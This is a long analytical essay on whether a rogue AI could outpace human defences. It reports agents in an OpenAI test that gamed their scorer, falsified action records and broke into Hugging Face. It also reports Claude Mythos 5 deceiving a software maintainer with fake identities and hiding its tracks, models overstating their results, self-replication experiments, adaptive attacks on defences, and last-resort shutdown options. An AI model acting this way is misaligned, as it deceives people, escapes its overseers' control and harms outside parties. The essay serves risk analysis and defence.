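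An AI adversary might also run out of room to improve. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that large amounts of computation give machines a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting, where teams of good forecasters with simple tools already get nearly everything they can out of the available data. Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replies that there is no reason evolution would have pushed human forecasting to its limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people also improve with training and better tools, including AI. Their answer is weaker if people lose access to those tools.

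In biology, p is usually low. Cells grow at their own pace, and researchers running a medical trial have to wait to see who falls ill. These waits would delay any attacker who needed to test something on living things, as well as the doctors trying to respond.

Ground war also has a low p, since armies have to move fuel, shells and vehicles over roads. But a single war can contain very different kinds of cycle, as the drone war in Ukraine does. A thousandfold increase in the speed of thought would transform the contest over radio frequencies but change the contest over interceptors much less.

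This matters particularly for extinction, which is a physical outcome. The time an attack needs to cripple the defender, K, probably consists mostly of physical work, so faster thinking could cut A from months to days and leave K at months or years. The main exceptions would be a discovery that made the physical work much quicker, or control of machines that people had already built and put in place.

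### Narayanan and Kapoor on the limits to speed

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue more generally that AI will change the world slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their original essay, describes three stages, each with speed limits: inventing better AI methods, making useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. Their later guide divides the last stage in two: people have to learn to use the products, and then organisations and laws may have to change. Its example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the problems caused by not modernising it are obvious. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes them as expecting transformative effects "on the timescale of decades".

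Some of the delay comes from having to learn in the real world. Prospect summarises two of their examples. Hospitals have tried tools that predict sepsis and similar conditions, and the tools have often failed in real use. Self-driving cars have taken much longer than their developers expected, because real roads have so many unusual situations. A developer can simulate a million miles of driving overnight, but the simulation will leave out whatever the developer didn't know about.

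Narayanan and Kapoor say that effects will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so METR's estimate doesn't refute their argument. They argue that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, which therefore can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a system that rewrote itself a hundred times would still have to wait for the results of a road test. For the same reason, they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

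This is a good argument about hospitals, law firms and car makers, but it applies less well to a hostile AI. Such an AI would not need a regulator's approval or a trained workforce, and it could accept failures that no hospital would. It would avoid many of the delays caused by law and habit, but would still face those caused by physics and unfamiliar situations.

Defenders would face all of these delays. If a power company takes two years to approve an AI security tool, its D is long for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They infer from the slow spread of AI that society has many chances to limit the risks before they materialise. That may be right about the years before a contest, but once a contest had begun, the same slowness would handicap the defenders.

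### Ways round the physical limits

People who expect faster change reply that an AI system could shorten the physical part of the work too. The most obvious way is simulation, which replaces physical trials with calculation and so raises p. Simulation works well when people already understand the rules of the system being simulated. An AI pilot can fly a huge number of simulated dogfights because engineers know a lot about how aircraft move, but nobody has an equally good simulator of a frightened government or a new disease.

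Running trials in parallel saves the most time when the trials don't depend on each other. If an engineer has 100 designs and each takes a week to test, one test rig will need nearly two years and 100 rigs will need a week. But if each design depends on what the engineer learned from the previous one, the other 99 rigs don't help. Contests with an adversary are often sequential in this way, because neither side can test its answer to the next countermeasure until it knows what the countermeasure is. A hundred rigs also take up space and need power, and other people may notice them.

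A system could also do the slow work before the contest started. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Capable, a company founded on the idea that AI will speed up drug discovery. To shorten its timeline, Capable built its own animal research facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept vets and researchers on standby. Blekhman concludes that these changes, not the AI, made the work faster. If so, a patient adversary could make similar preparations and have a short cycle once the contest began. The defenders could prepare too, but they might not know that a contest was coming. However, preparation only helps with moves that somebody has foreseen, and the adversary would have to go unnoticed while it prepared.

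Capable is now hiring engineers to automate its laboratory with robotic arms and machines that handle liquids. Robots can repeat a task precisely and work through the night, which removes some of the waiting between steps. But they can't make a cell divide sooner, and somebody has to build and repair them.

Together these methods could make physical work several times faster, perhaps more in some fields. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that if AI keeps growing, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". That is a tenfold acceleration, far less than a thousandfold one, although MacAskill and Moorhouse think larger accelerations are quite possible. If physical work didn't speed up at all, even a tenfold acceleration would require thinking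 to make up at least 90 per cent of technological progress. Rendall and colleagues also report sceptics' objection that the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production.

### Decisions too fast for people

In some contests, the human is the slowest part of the cycle. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told BBC Science Focus about a simulated dogfight organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The AI pilot beat the human every time, partly with split-second shots too precise for a person to make.

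Scharre also described what some Chinese scholars have called a singularity on the battlefield. At that point, machines make decisions faster than people can understand them, so commanders "effectively have to turn over the keys" to autonomous systems. They might do so unwillingly, because if one army gains an advantage by letting machines decide, its rivals are under pressure to do the same. Scharre expects armies to hand over more and more decisions for this reason.

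Delegation solves the problem when human approval causes most of the delay. If a program can detect a break-in and disconnect the affected computer in two seconds, but an official needs half an hour to approve the disconnection, removing the approval makes the response about 900 times faster. Real approvals can take much longer, and officials were slow to respond in crisis exercises run by RAND. But if countering an attack requires a new interceptor that takes four months to build, removing the same approval saves only half an hour. A battlefield singularity is therefore more plausible in air combat or on computer networks than in a whole war.

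AI may also make bad decisions. Rendall and colleagues accept that delegating to AI could make decisions more rational, but warn that a system short of superintelligence might overlook things that people grasp intuitively. It could also reproduce the biases in its training data, and an adversary could manipulate it. People who didn't recognise these weaknesses might rely on it too much, particularly in a crisis.

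Manipulation is the greatest worry when the adversary is an AI system. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign needed only a false story to get Claude to attack organisations, which it would normally have refused to do. An adversary that learned to deceive an automated defence could make it attack the wrong target or ignore the right one before anyone had time to notice. If many organisations used the same model, the same deception might work on all of them.

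How much to delegate therefore depends on what happens if the machine is wrong. If a program disconnects an office computer by mistake, the office can reconnect it and lose only an hour's work. A missile launch can't be undone, and US policy is to keep people involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre says that Russia and China have not made similar commitments, though Rendall and colleagues mention more recent assurances from several countries. They doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, and point out that the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system set a precedent for automating the decision to launch.

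## What machine systems do when a route is blocked

Even a fast adversary needs another method to try once a defence works. Premise 3 of the argument is that an AI system could observe human defences and change its methods. Some changes are much harder than others. A burglar who finds the front door locked can switch to a method he already knows, such as trying the windows. He can combine known methods, such as posing as a meter reader in the afternoon to unlatch a window, then climbing through it that evening. Or he can invent a method that no burglar has used before.

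An attacker that only switches between known methods eventually runs out of them. Combining methods gives it many more options. With 20 methods, it can try 20 single steps or 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 sequences of three different steps. Most of these sequences would be useless, and a sequence fails if any step fails. Blocking one method therefore removes 5 per cent of the single steps but 15 per cent of the three-step sequences. An attacker can also invent new methods, a possibility that Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws leaves out. A defender can't study a method that doesn't exist yet, but a general precaution, such as keeping nothing valuable in the house, may still defeat it.

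### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

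OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, which the test's designers did not intend. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible realised that it could leave messages on a shared service for installing software, and asked for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing on the service. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

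According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents took four hours to find a way to work out the hidden code for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the specified flaw, so they tried to fool it. Some tried to swap their target programs for easier ones, and others worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. One agent did much of the organising and sent out hundreds of assignments. Several agents agreed to ruin their own chances of passing so that the others could learn about the scorer.

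The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials that people had left exposed online. Early the next morning, it found a way to extract private data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join. About 700 eventually took part. Investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in learning about the scorer or getting access to it. Many were also looking for solutions to their tasks, and 21 aimed to help other agents.

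The attack lasted about three days from the discovery of the credentials, and human defenders were only partly responsible for ending it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' software had identified as the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The worst of the break-in happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among its improvements an alarm that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

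Some agents then turned back to OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they gained full control of a cluster of research computers before a security alert on 19 July led the company to start shutting down the runs.

Sharing made the agents much more effective. If each of n agents has an independent chance p of making some discovery, the chance that at least one of them makes it is

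1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, 1,200 agents have a 70 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A message board lets all 1,200 benefit from that success, rather than only the agent that achieved it. Wijk and colleagues think that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They also warn that they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which may have made the collaboration look more impressive than it was. The agents got in each other's way by overwriting each other's work and ignoring requests to pause, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky step.

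Nearly everything the agents did was switching or combining methods. They chained together several software flaws, and the previously unknown ones were of familiar kinds. They also set up personal mailboxes and began signing their messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. People invented both practices long ago, but the agents adopted them within five days without being told to.

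OpenAI had already closed the agents' channel once. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and at the start of July their activity crashed the software service. The security team blocked one of the routes they had used and rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next evening there was a new message board. Neither side really understood that it was in a contest, though the timing makes it look as if the agents adapted to the block in about a day. The people who rebuilt the service didn't know how much the messages mattered, and the new agents could no longer read the old messages, so they were rediscovering the idea more than responding to the block.

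After Hugging Face revoked their access, some agents decided to wait instead of trying something else, and one guessed that the server was overloaded.

The agents were most likely to go out of bounds when the intended route was blocked. OpenAI found that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22 per cent of all tasks but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This is awkward for defenders, because a successful countermeasure affects an adversary in much the same way as an impossible task. It closes the easy route and gives a persistent system a reason to look for others.

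The agents did all of this to get a passing mark, and their reasoning shows no sign that they aimed to harm humanity. They often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and the group rejected a proposal to email a real person under a pretext, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for several hours joined the attack. OpenAI had also left out most of the safeguards it uses with customers. When it later ran the same kind of test with the software and instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT service, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but a rogue AI would presumably not run with those instructions.

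### Pressure on a software maintainer

The agents at Hugging Face worked almost entirely against machines. Later in July, a different model tried to get past a person during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts at one cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In ten of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer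 to approve the code.

When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Jackson and colleagues list both hiding from a defence and getting round it among an attacker's options. The episode is a clearer example of premise 3 than most of what happened at Hugging Face, because the model was responding to what a person had just done.

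The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Its staff stopped every run within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began. One agent had also left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind, so a run could still have effects after it was stopped.

Blocked routes again played a part in some runs, where a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. In others, it had all the instructions it needed and went out of bounds anyway. Nobody had told it not to deceive people, because AISI had assumed that models with alignment training would not need to be told.

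Mythos 5 might have thought that the maintainer was part of the exercise. In October, AISI (2026) published a further account of the incident, based on simulated versions of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that an attack would harm real people. The researchers saw similar behaviour in models from other companies, though less of it. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of failed alignment, even when a model's reasoning suggests it thinks it is in a simulation.

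Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed test and remarked more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the newer models might behave worse when they see no sign of a test, and the results would overstate their safety.

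Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the task as retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Mythos 5 deceived people to finish that task, which is different from wanting to harm them and very different from wanting to harm everyone. But premise 1 already assumes the hostile aim, so the incident bears on a different part of the argument. It is evidence that a model can use deception as a means without anyone suggesting it.

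### Inventing a new method

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated these results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results mostly show how well they could apply somebody else's idea.

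In mathematics, by contrast, AI solved some of the most famous open problems in 2026, and in November it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The systems that did this belong to the same generation of technology as the models that could not rediscover a training method.

Cheap, quick feedback is an attractive explanation. A computer can check a formal proof almost at once, while a researcher testing an idea about training has to train a model and measure the result. Suppose one idea in 1,000 works and somebody has $5,000 to spend. At $100 per trial, the money covers 50 trials and gives about a 5 per cent chance of at least one success, by the same formula as for the agents on the message board. At one cent per trial, it covers 500,000 trials, and success is practically certain.

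*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a smaller experiment in which three models were asked to shorten the time it takes to train a small image-recognition network to 94 per cent accuracy on a single chip. Each run takes seconds, so a model can test many ideas in a day. As the title indicates ("SOTA" stands for "state of the art"), the leading model was Claude Fable 5, which managed 2 per cent in Epoch AI's test. It also led in specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. However, speeding up an existing program is a more modest goal than inventing a method, so the two experiments differ in more than the speed of feedback.

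The Hugging Face agents illustrate what happens when feedback is missing. An agent could learn how the scorer worked only by submitting an answer, and submitting ended its run. So although the agents broke into a well-defended company within days, they never corrected a simple mistake about their own test. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had got the hidden code, so the agents could have submitted it on the first night and passed.

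Feedback is probably only part of the explanation. People hear about the problems AI has solved and seldom about the ones it failed to solve, whereas Epoch AI chose its problem in advance and published the failure. A proof may also be a very long combination of known ideas, which would make it as much like the chained software flaws as like true invention. The line between combining and inventing is blurred, and the distinction makes no difference to a defender who loses to a combination of 50 familiar steps.

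Anthropic's description of its models fits a similar pattern. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's view that Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Those few decisions may matter most. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic likewise covers only well-specified tasks, where success is easy to measure.

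If feedback matters this much, an adversary would be most inventive where it could practise in private and with little effort, mainly against software. It would find it harder to invent new methods against a government or an army, because each attempt would take a long time, might reveal the adversary and could not be repeated under the same conditions. Defenders can also make feedback worse. The agent that mistook a revoked password for an overloaded server learned almost nothing from being blocked, because nobody had told it that it was blocked.

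### Weak players against superhuman Go programs

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's pieces. Programs have been stronger than the best human players for about a decade. The rules are fixed and the winner is always clear, so researchers can measure what happens when a weaker player searches for a stronger one's mistakes.

Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although human amateurs can beat the attacker. It led KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to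 the threat until it was too late to escape.

One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, is a strong amateur player but well below the top professionals. He learned the trick by studying the attacking program's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The program had already found the method, so Pelrine only had to switch to it.

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues then tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The retrained KataGo coped well with the original attack, but a newly trained attacker beat it in 91 per cent of games. For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against an attacker and training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, the final attacker still won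 81 per cent of games. The third defence, a new Go program built on a different type of neural network, lost 78 per cent of its games to an attacker trained against it.

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same encircling tactic. The defended programs had learned to recognise the examples in their training but not the tactic in general, which a person can grasp after seeing a few games. Each time the researchers blocked particular attacks, the attacker found a similar one that worked.

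These results give some hope to people facing a more intelligent AI. KataGo was far better at Go than Pelrine and still lost to him, so a system can be better overall and still have a weakness that an inferior opponent can use. But the attacking program found this weakness by playing enormous numbers of practice games against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from them, and nobody had found it in ordinary play. A hostile AI in hiding would not give people that opportunity, although its makers might still have an earlier version to practise on.

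An AI attacker could use the same approach against human defences. If thousands of organisations relied on the same AI model to detect intruders, an attacker with a copy of that model could practise against it until it found an attack the model missed. The defenders would see none of the failed attempts. They could retrain the model after the first successful attack, as KataGo's developers did, but the attacker could then practise against the new version if it got a copy.

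A game of Go lacks several things that would help a real defender. KataGo played alone, with no second program watching for the trick and no human able to stop the game. Beating KataGo also gave the attacker nothing beyond a win at Go.

### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Security researchers had learned the same lesson long before the Go experiments. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Enemies capture machines and bribe clerks, so an army that relies on a secret design may lose its protection without realising it.

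The same reasoning applies to testing. Engineers who test a new defence only against existing attacks learn how it performs against attackers who don't know about it. In an adaptive test, the attacker gets a full description of the defence and designs an attack to beat it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues ran such tests on 13 published defences for AI systems in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Most of the defences were designed to stop people from fooling image-recognition programs with slightly altered pictures. The researchers got past all 13, even though the designers of many of them had tried adaptive tests themselves.

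In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 defences meant to stop people from tricking language models into misbehaving. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that attacks almost never worked. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

An adaptive test can be too pessimistic. Real attackers may never learn how a defence works, and they usually can't make thousands of attempts without anybody noticing. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding and a 5 per cent chance of getting the attacker caught and shut out. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of success is

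0.01/(0.01 + 0.05),

or about 17 per cent. Without the risk of getting caught, success would only be a matter of time. A defence that lets some attacks through can therefore still protect people fairly well if it also catches attackers.

That protection weakens if a caught attacker can return. An attacker that has five identities and loses one each time it is caught has about a 60 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one, even if it learns nothing between attempts. Mythos 5 considered returning in this way when someone questioned its code. A defender can respond by making new identities hard to get, or by learning enough from each failed attack to recognise the next one.

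Some AI companies now use their own models as the adaptive attacker. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has been expanding its use of models to search continuously for ways out of the isolated environments where it runs its agents. This is a much harder test than a list of old attacks, and it can run every night. Its main weakness is that a company can test only with the models it has, which may miss a way out that a more capable system would find.

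## Shutdown, copies and dependence on people

According to premise 5, an AI system could keep going through setbacks and after society had collapsed. This requires surviving people's attempts to remove it and operating without human labour, and a system can have one of these abilities without the other. Some computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have survived for years while security teams tried to delete them, but all of them would stop without electricity. The two Voyager space probes have worked for nearly fifty years without anyone replacing a part, but NASA could end either mission with a radio command. An AI system that meant to hunt down the survivors of a collapse would need both abilities.

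### What a rogue AI needs to stay running

A rogue AI first needs a copy of its weights, the file that holds its parameters. Without one, it can run only where its developer runs it, and the developer can switch it off. One model used in the tests in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) takes up about 119 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI guard the weights of their best models, but the makers of open-weight models publish theirs, so a rogue AI of that kind could download its own.

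It also needs computers. Capable models usually run on servers with specialised chips and a lot of memory, which only a small fraction of servers on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think finding servers that are both suitable and badly protected would probably be the main bottleneck outside a laboratory.

A rogue AI could rent chips instead, if it had money. The smaller models in the same tests need a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. At $2, one copy running all year would cost about $17,500, and a thousand copies would cost $17.5 million. The AI would have to earn or steal that much without anyone tracing the payments. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, found that models handled the websites of computer rental companies well and had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. The models failed completely at an identity check like those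 banks use, though AISI expected later models to do much better.

Finally, the AI has to avoid discovery. METR's researchers, quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, judged that the agents of February and March 2026 could not have hidden a sizeable rogue operation from a company that was actively investigating. The break-in at Hugging Face in July doesn't contradict this, because nobody at OpenAI was reportedly looking for such an operation at the time.

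The signs of a new copy outside the developer's computers are large file transfers and heavy chip use. Companies that work with AI see both every day, so they can easily miss these signs. In tests by Air and colleagues, making a new copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while they cite an industry median of ten days for an organisation to detect an intruder.

These needs conflict. A copy that hides on a few stolen machines costs little to run and is hard to find, but it has little computing power. Earning money, renting thousands of chips and attacking people all leave traces.

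### Tests of self-replication

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Most of the evidence at the time came from tests of individual steps in that process.

RepliBench, published the following spring, broke the problem into 20 groups of tasks. AISI tested seven models, and the best had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it met that standard in nine groups. The standard is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. According to AISI, a model that fails at an essential step probably can't replicate, but one that passes each step separately may still fail to put them together.

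In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported tests of the whole sequence, in which they told agents to break into a test server, install a model on it and start the new copy. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. GPT-5 never succeeded, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent. The agents installed an open-weight model that the researchers had provided, not copies of themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. A rogue AI that did the same would gain an assistant that might not share its goals.

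Some open-weight models copied themselves, and the best succeeded in 33 per cent of runs. In one demonstration, a person gave a single instruction to a model that fits on one chip, and it spread from Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The test servers were easy targets, each with one deliberate weakness and none of the usual defences. The agents had to find the weakness themselves, but the researchers gave them the server's address and told them to replicate. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its own evaluations, even as success rates in those evaluations rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

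In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, consider much cheaper hardware, such as smart ovens and television boxes. They think small models may be only months away from spreading between such devices on their own. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can already do many of the steps but make mistakes when doing them all in order. A larger model, GLM-5.2, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps.

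*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes how the Anthropic team split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 linked television boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. That is about 18 words a minute at most, slower than most people type. In a separate test, GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated devices in four out of five trials, but the devices didn't ask for a password. The team wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Saxton then put a far smaller model on the computer that controls his lights, and it tried to switch on a garage light that he doesn't have.

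A network of television boxes would therefore be hard to shut down, but it would run the model slowly. A data centre can run a single copy at perhaps 3,000 words a minute. Matching that output would take about 170 groups of 15 boxes, each running its own slow copy. The same model might be both the fast adversary of premise 4 and the durable one of premise 5, but it could not be both at once on these boxes.

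*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, describes the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It bases this on only two studies, both from 2025, so it omits the newer results. But its main reservation still applies to them, because nobody has shown an AI system acquiring resources, evading detection and expanding its computing power without human help against realistic obstacles.

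### Copying against deleting

If copies do spread, defenders must delete them faster than they multiply. Zhou and Freeman expect a population on cheap devices to double within days. If it doubled every three days, it would grow by 26 per cent a day, and defenders would have to delete more than 21 per cent of the copies every day to shrink it. If they deleted 99 per cent in one sweep and then stopped, the population would recover in 20 days.

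In practice it might not recover at all. Defenders would normally repair the weakness that let the copies in, and the supply of badly protected devices is finite. Faster detection also helps. If a copy makes one attempt an hour and 1 per cent of attempts succeed, a copy that lasts ten days will leave 2.4 new copies on average, and the population will grow, but a copy found within a day will leave at most 0.24, and the population will die out.

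Complete removal is rare even with ordinary worms. Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from 2008, and it was still on hundreds of thousands of them a decade later. It did little harm by then because security companies had cut it off from whoever controlled it. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers self-replicating AI less novel than it seems. But unlike an ordinary worm, an AI system can work out how to use an unfamiliar device. A small model in Zhou and Freeman's tests got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. An AI system also makes its own decisions, so defenders couldn't make it harmless by cutting it off from a controller.

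### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) considers three options that the United States could carry out at short notice and on its own. It assumes that a rogue AI that threatens everyone has spread around the world and that ordinary removal has failed.

The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from nuclear weapons exploded in space that can destroy electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, and the only way to find out is to try it. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse considerably, and large data centres may be among the better shielded. The power grid is more exposed, so the attack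 could seriously harm the people it was meant to save. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from working together. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it:

- **Disrupting the routing of traffic** would require control of nearly all the largest network operators, and many of them are outside the United States.
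- **Disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses** is more feasible, since nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States. But most name lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numbers directly.
- **Physically disconnecting the network** would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and some traffic would still find a way through.

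Any of these would seriously disrupt banking, public safety and the control of power and water systems, but wouldn't delete any copies of the AI. People would have to track down the copies without the internet.

The third option is specialised AI, far more aggressive than the defensive AI already in ordinary use. One type, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. Another, hunter/killer AI, would find and delete the rogue copies. It could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only stolen machines. But to win, hunter/killer AI might need the same independence that made the rogue AI dangerous, and people could lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, but calls it highly speculative.

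He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and the details support this. But he chose them because they could reach the whole world and because one country could use them alone. He deliberately left out cutting power to particular data centres, isolating parts of a network and bargaining with the AI, measures that governments would probably try first.

Vermeer also assumes that the rogue AI can function without human maintainers. His test for the electromagnetic pulse is whether it would do more harm to the AI's plans than to people's efforts to survive. Computers can't run without electricity, while people lived without it for most of history, although suddenly losing it today would kill a great many of them. If the AI needed human maintainers, it would be less likely to outlast the pulse, which would still be a catastrophe.

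### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND has also studied how a government might respond in the first days. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack without human control. The agents have spread worldwide and started to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

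Attribution caused the most trouble. Players who suspected China saw an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves around Taiwan, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. The government couldn't do both, and a wrong guess could have turned the most useful ally into an enemy. Waiting for certainty was also risky, because with a doubling time of three days, the number of copies would grow fivefold in a week. Some players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

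The players also wanted to shut down dangerous machines without shutting down everything, and concluded that the government had little ability to do so. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. The companies that made and ran the machines would have to help, and many of those companies are abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into robots and vehicles. Others worried about security and civil rights. An attacker who gained control of the switches could use them too.

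In all four runs, players asked for a way to counterattack, backups for essential services and a private channel to China set up in advance. They also wanted a written plan and experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system. Some players thought civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would smash equipment the country needed.

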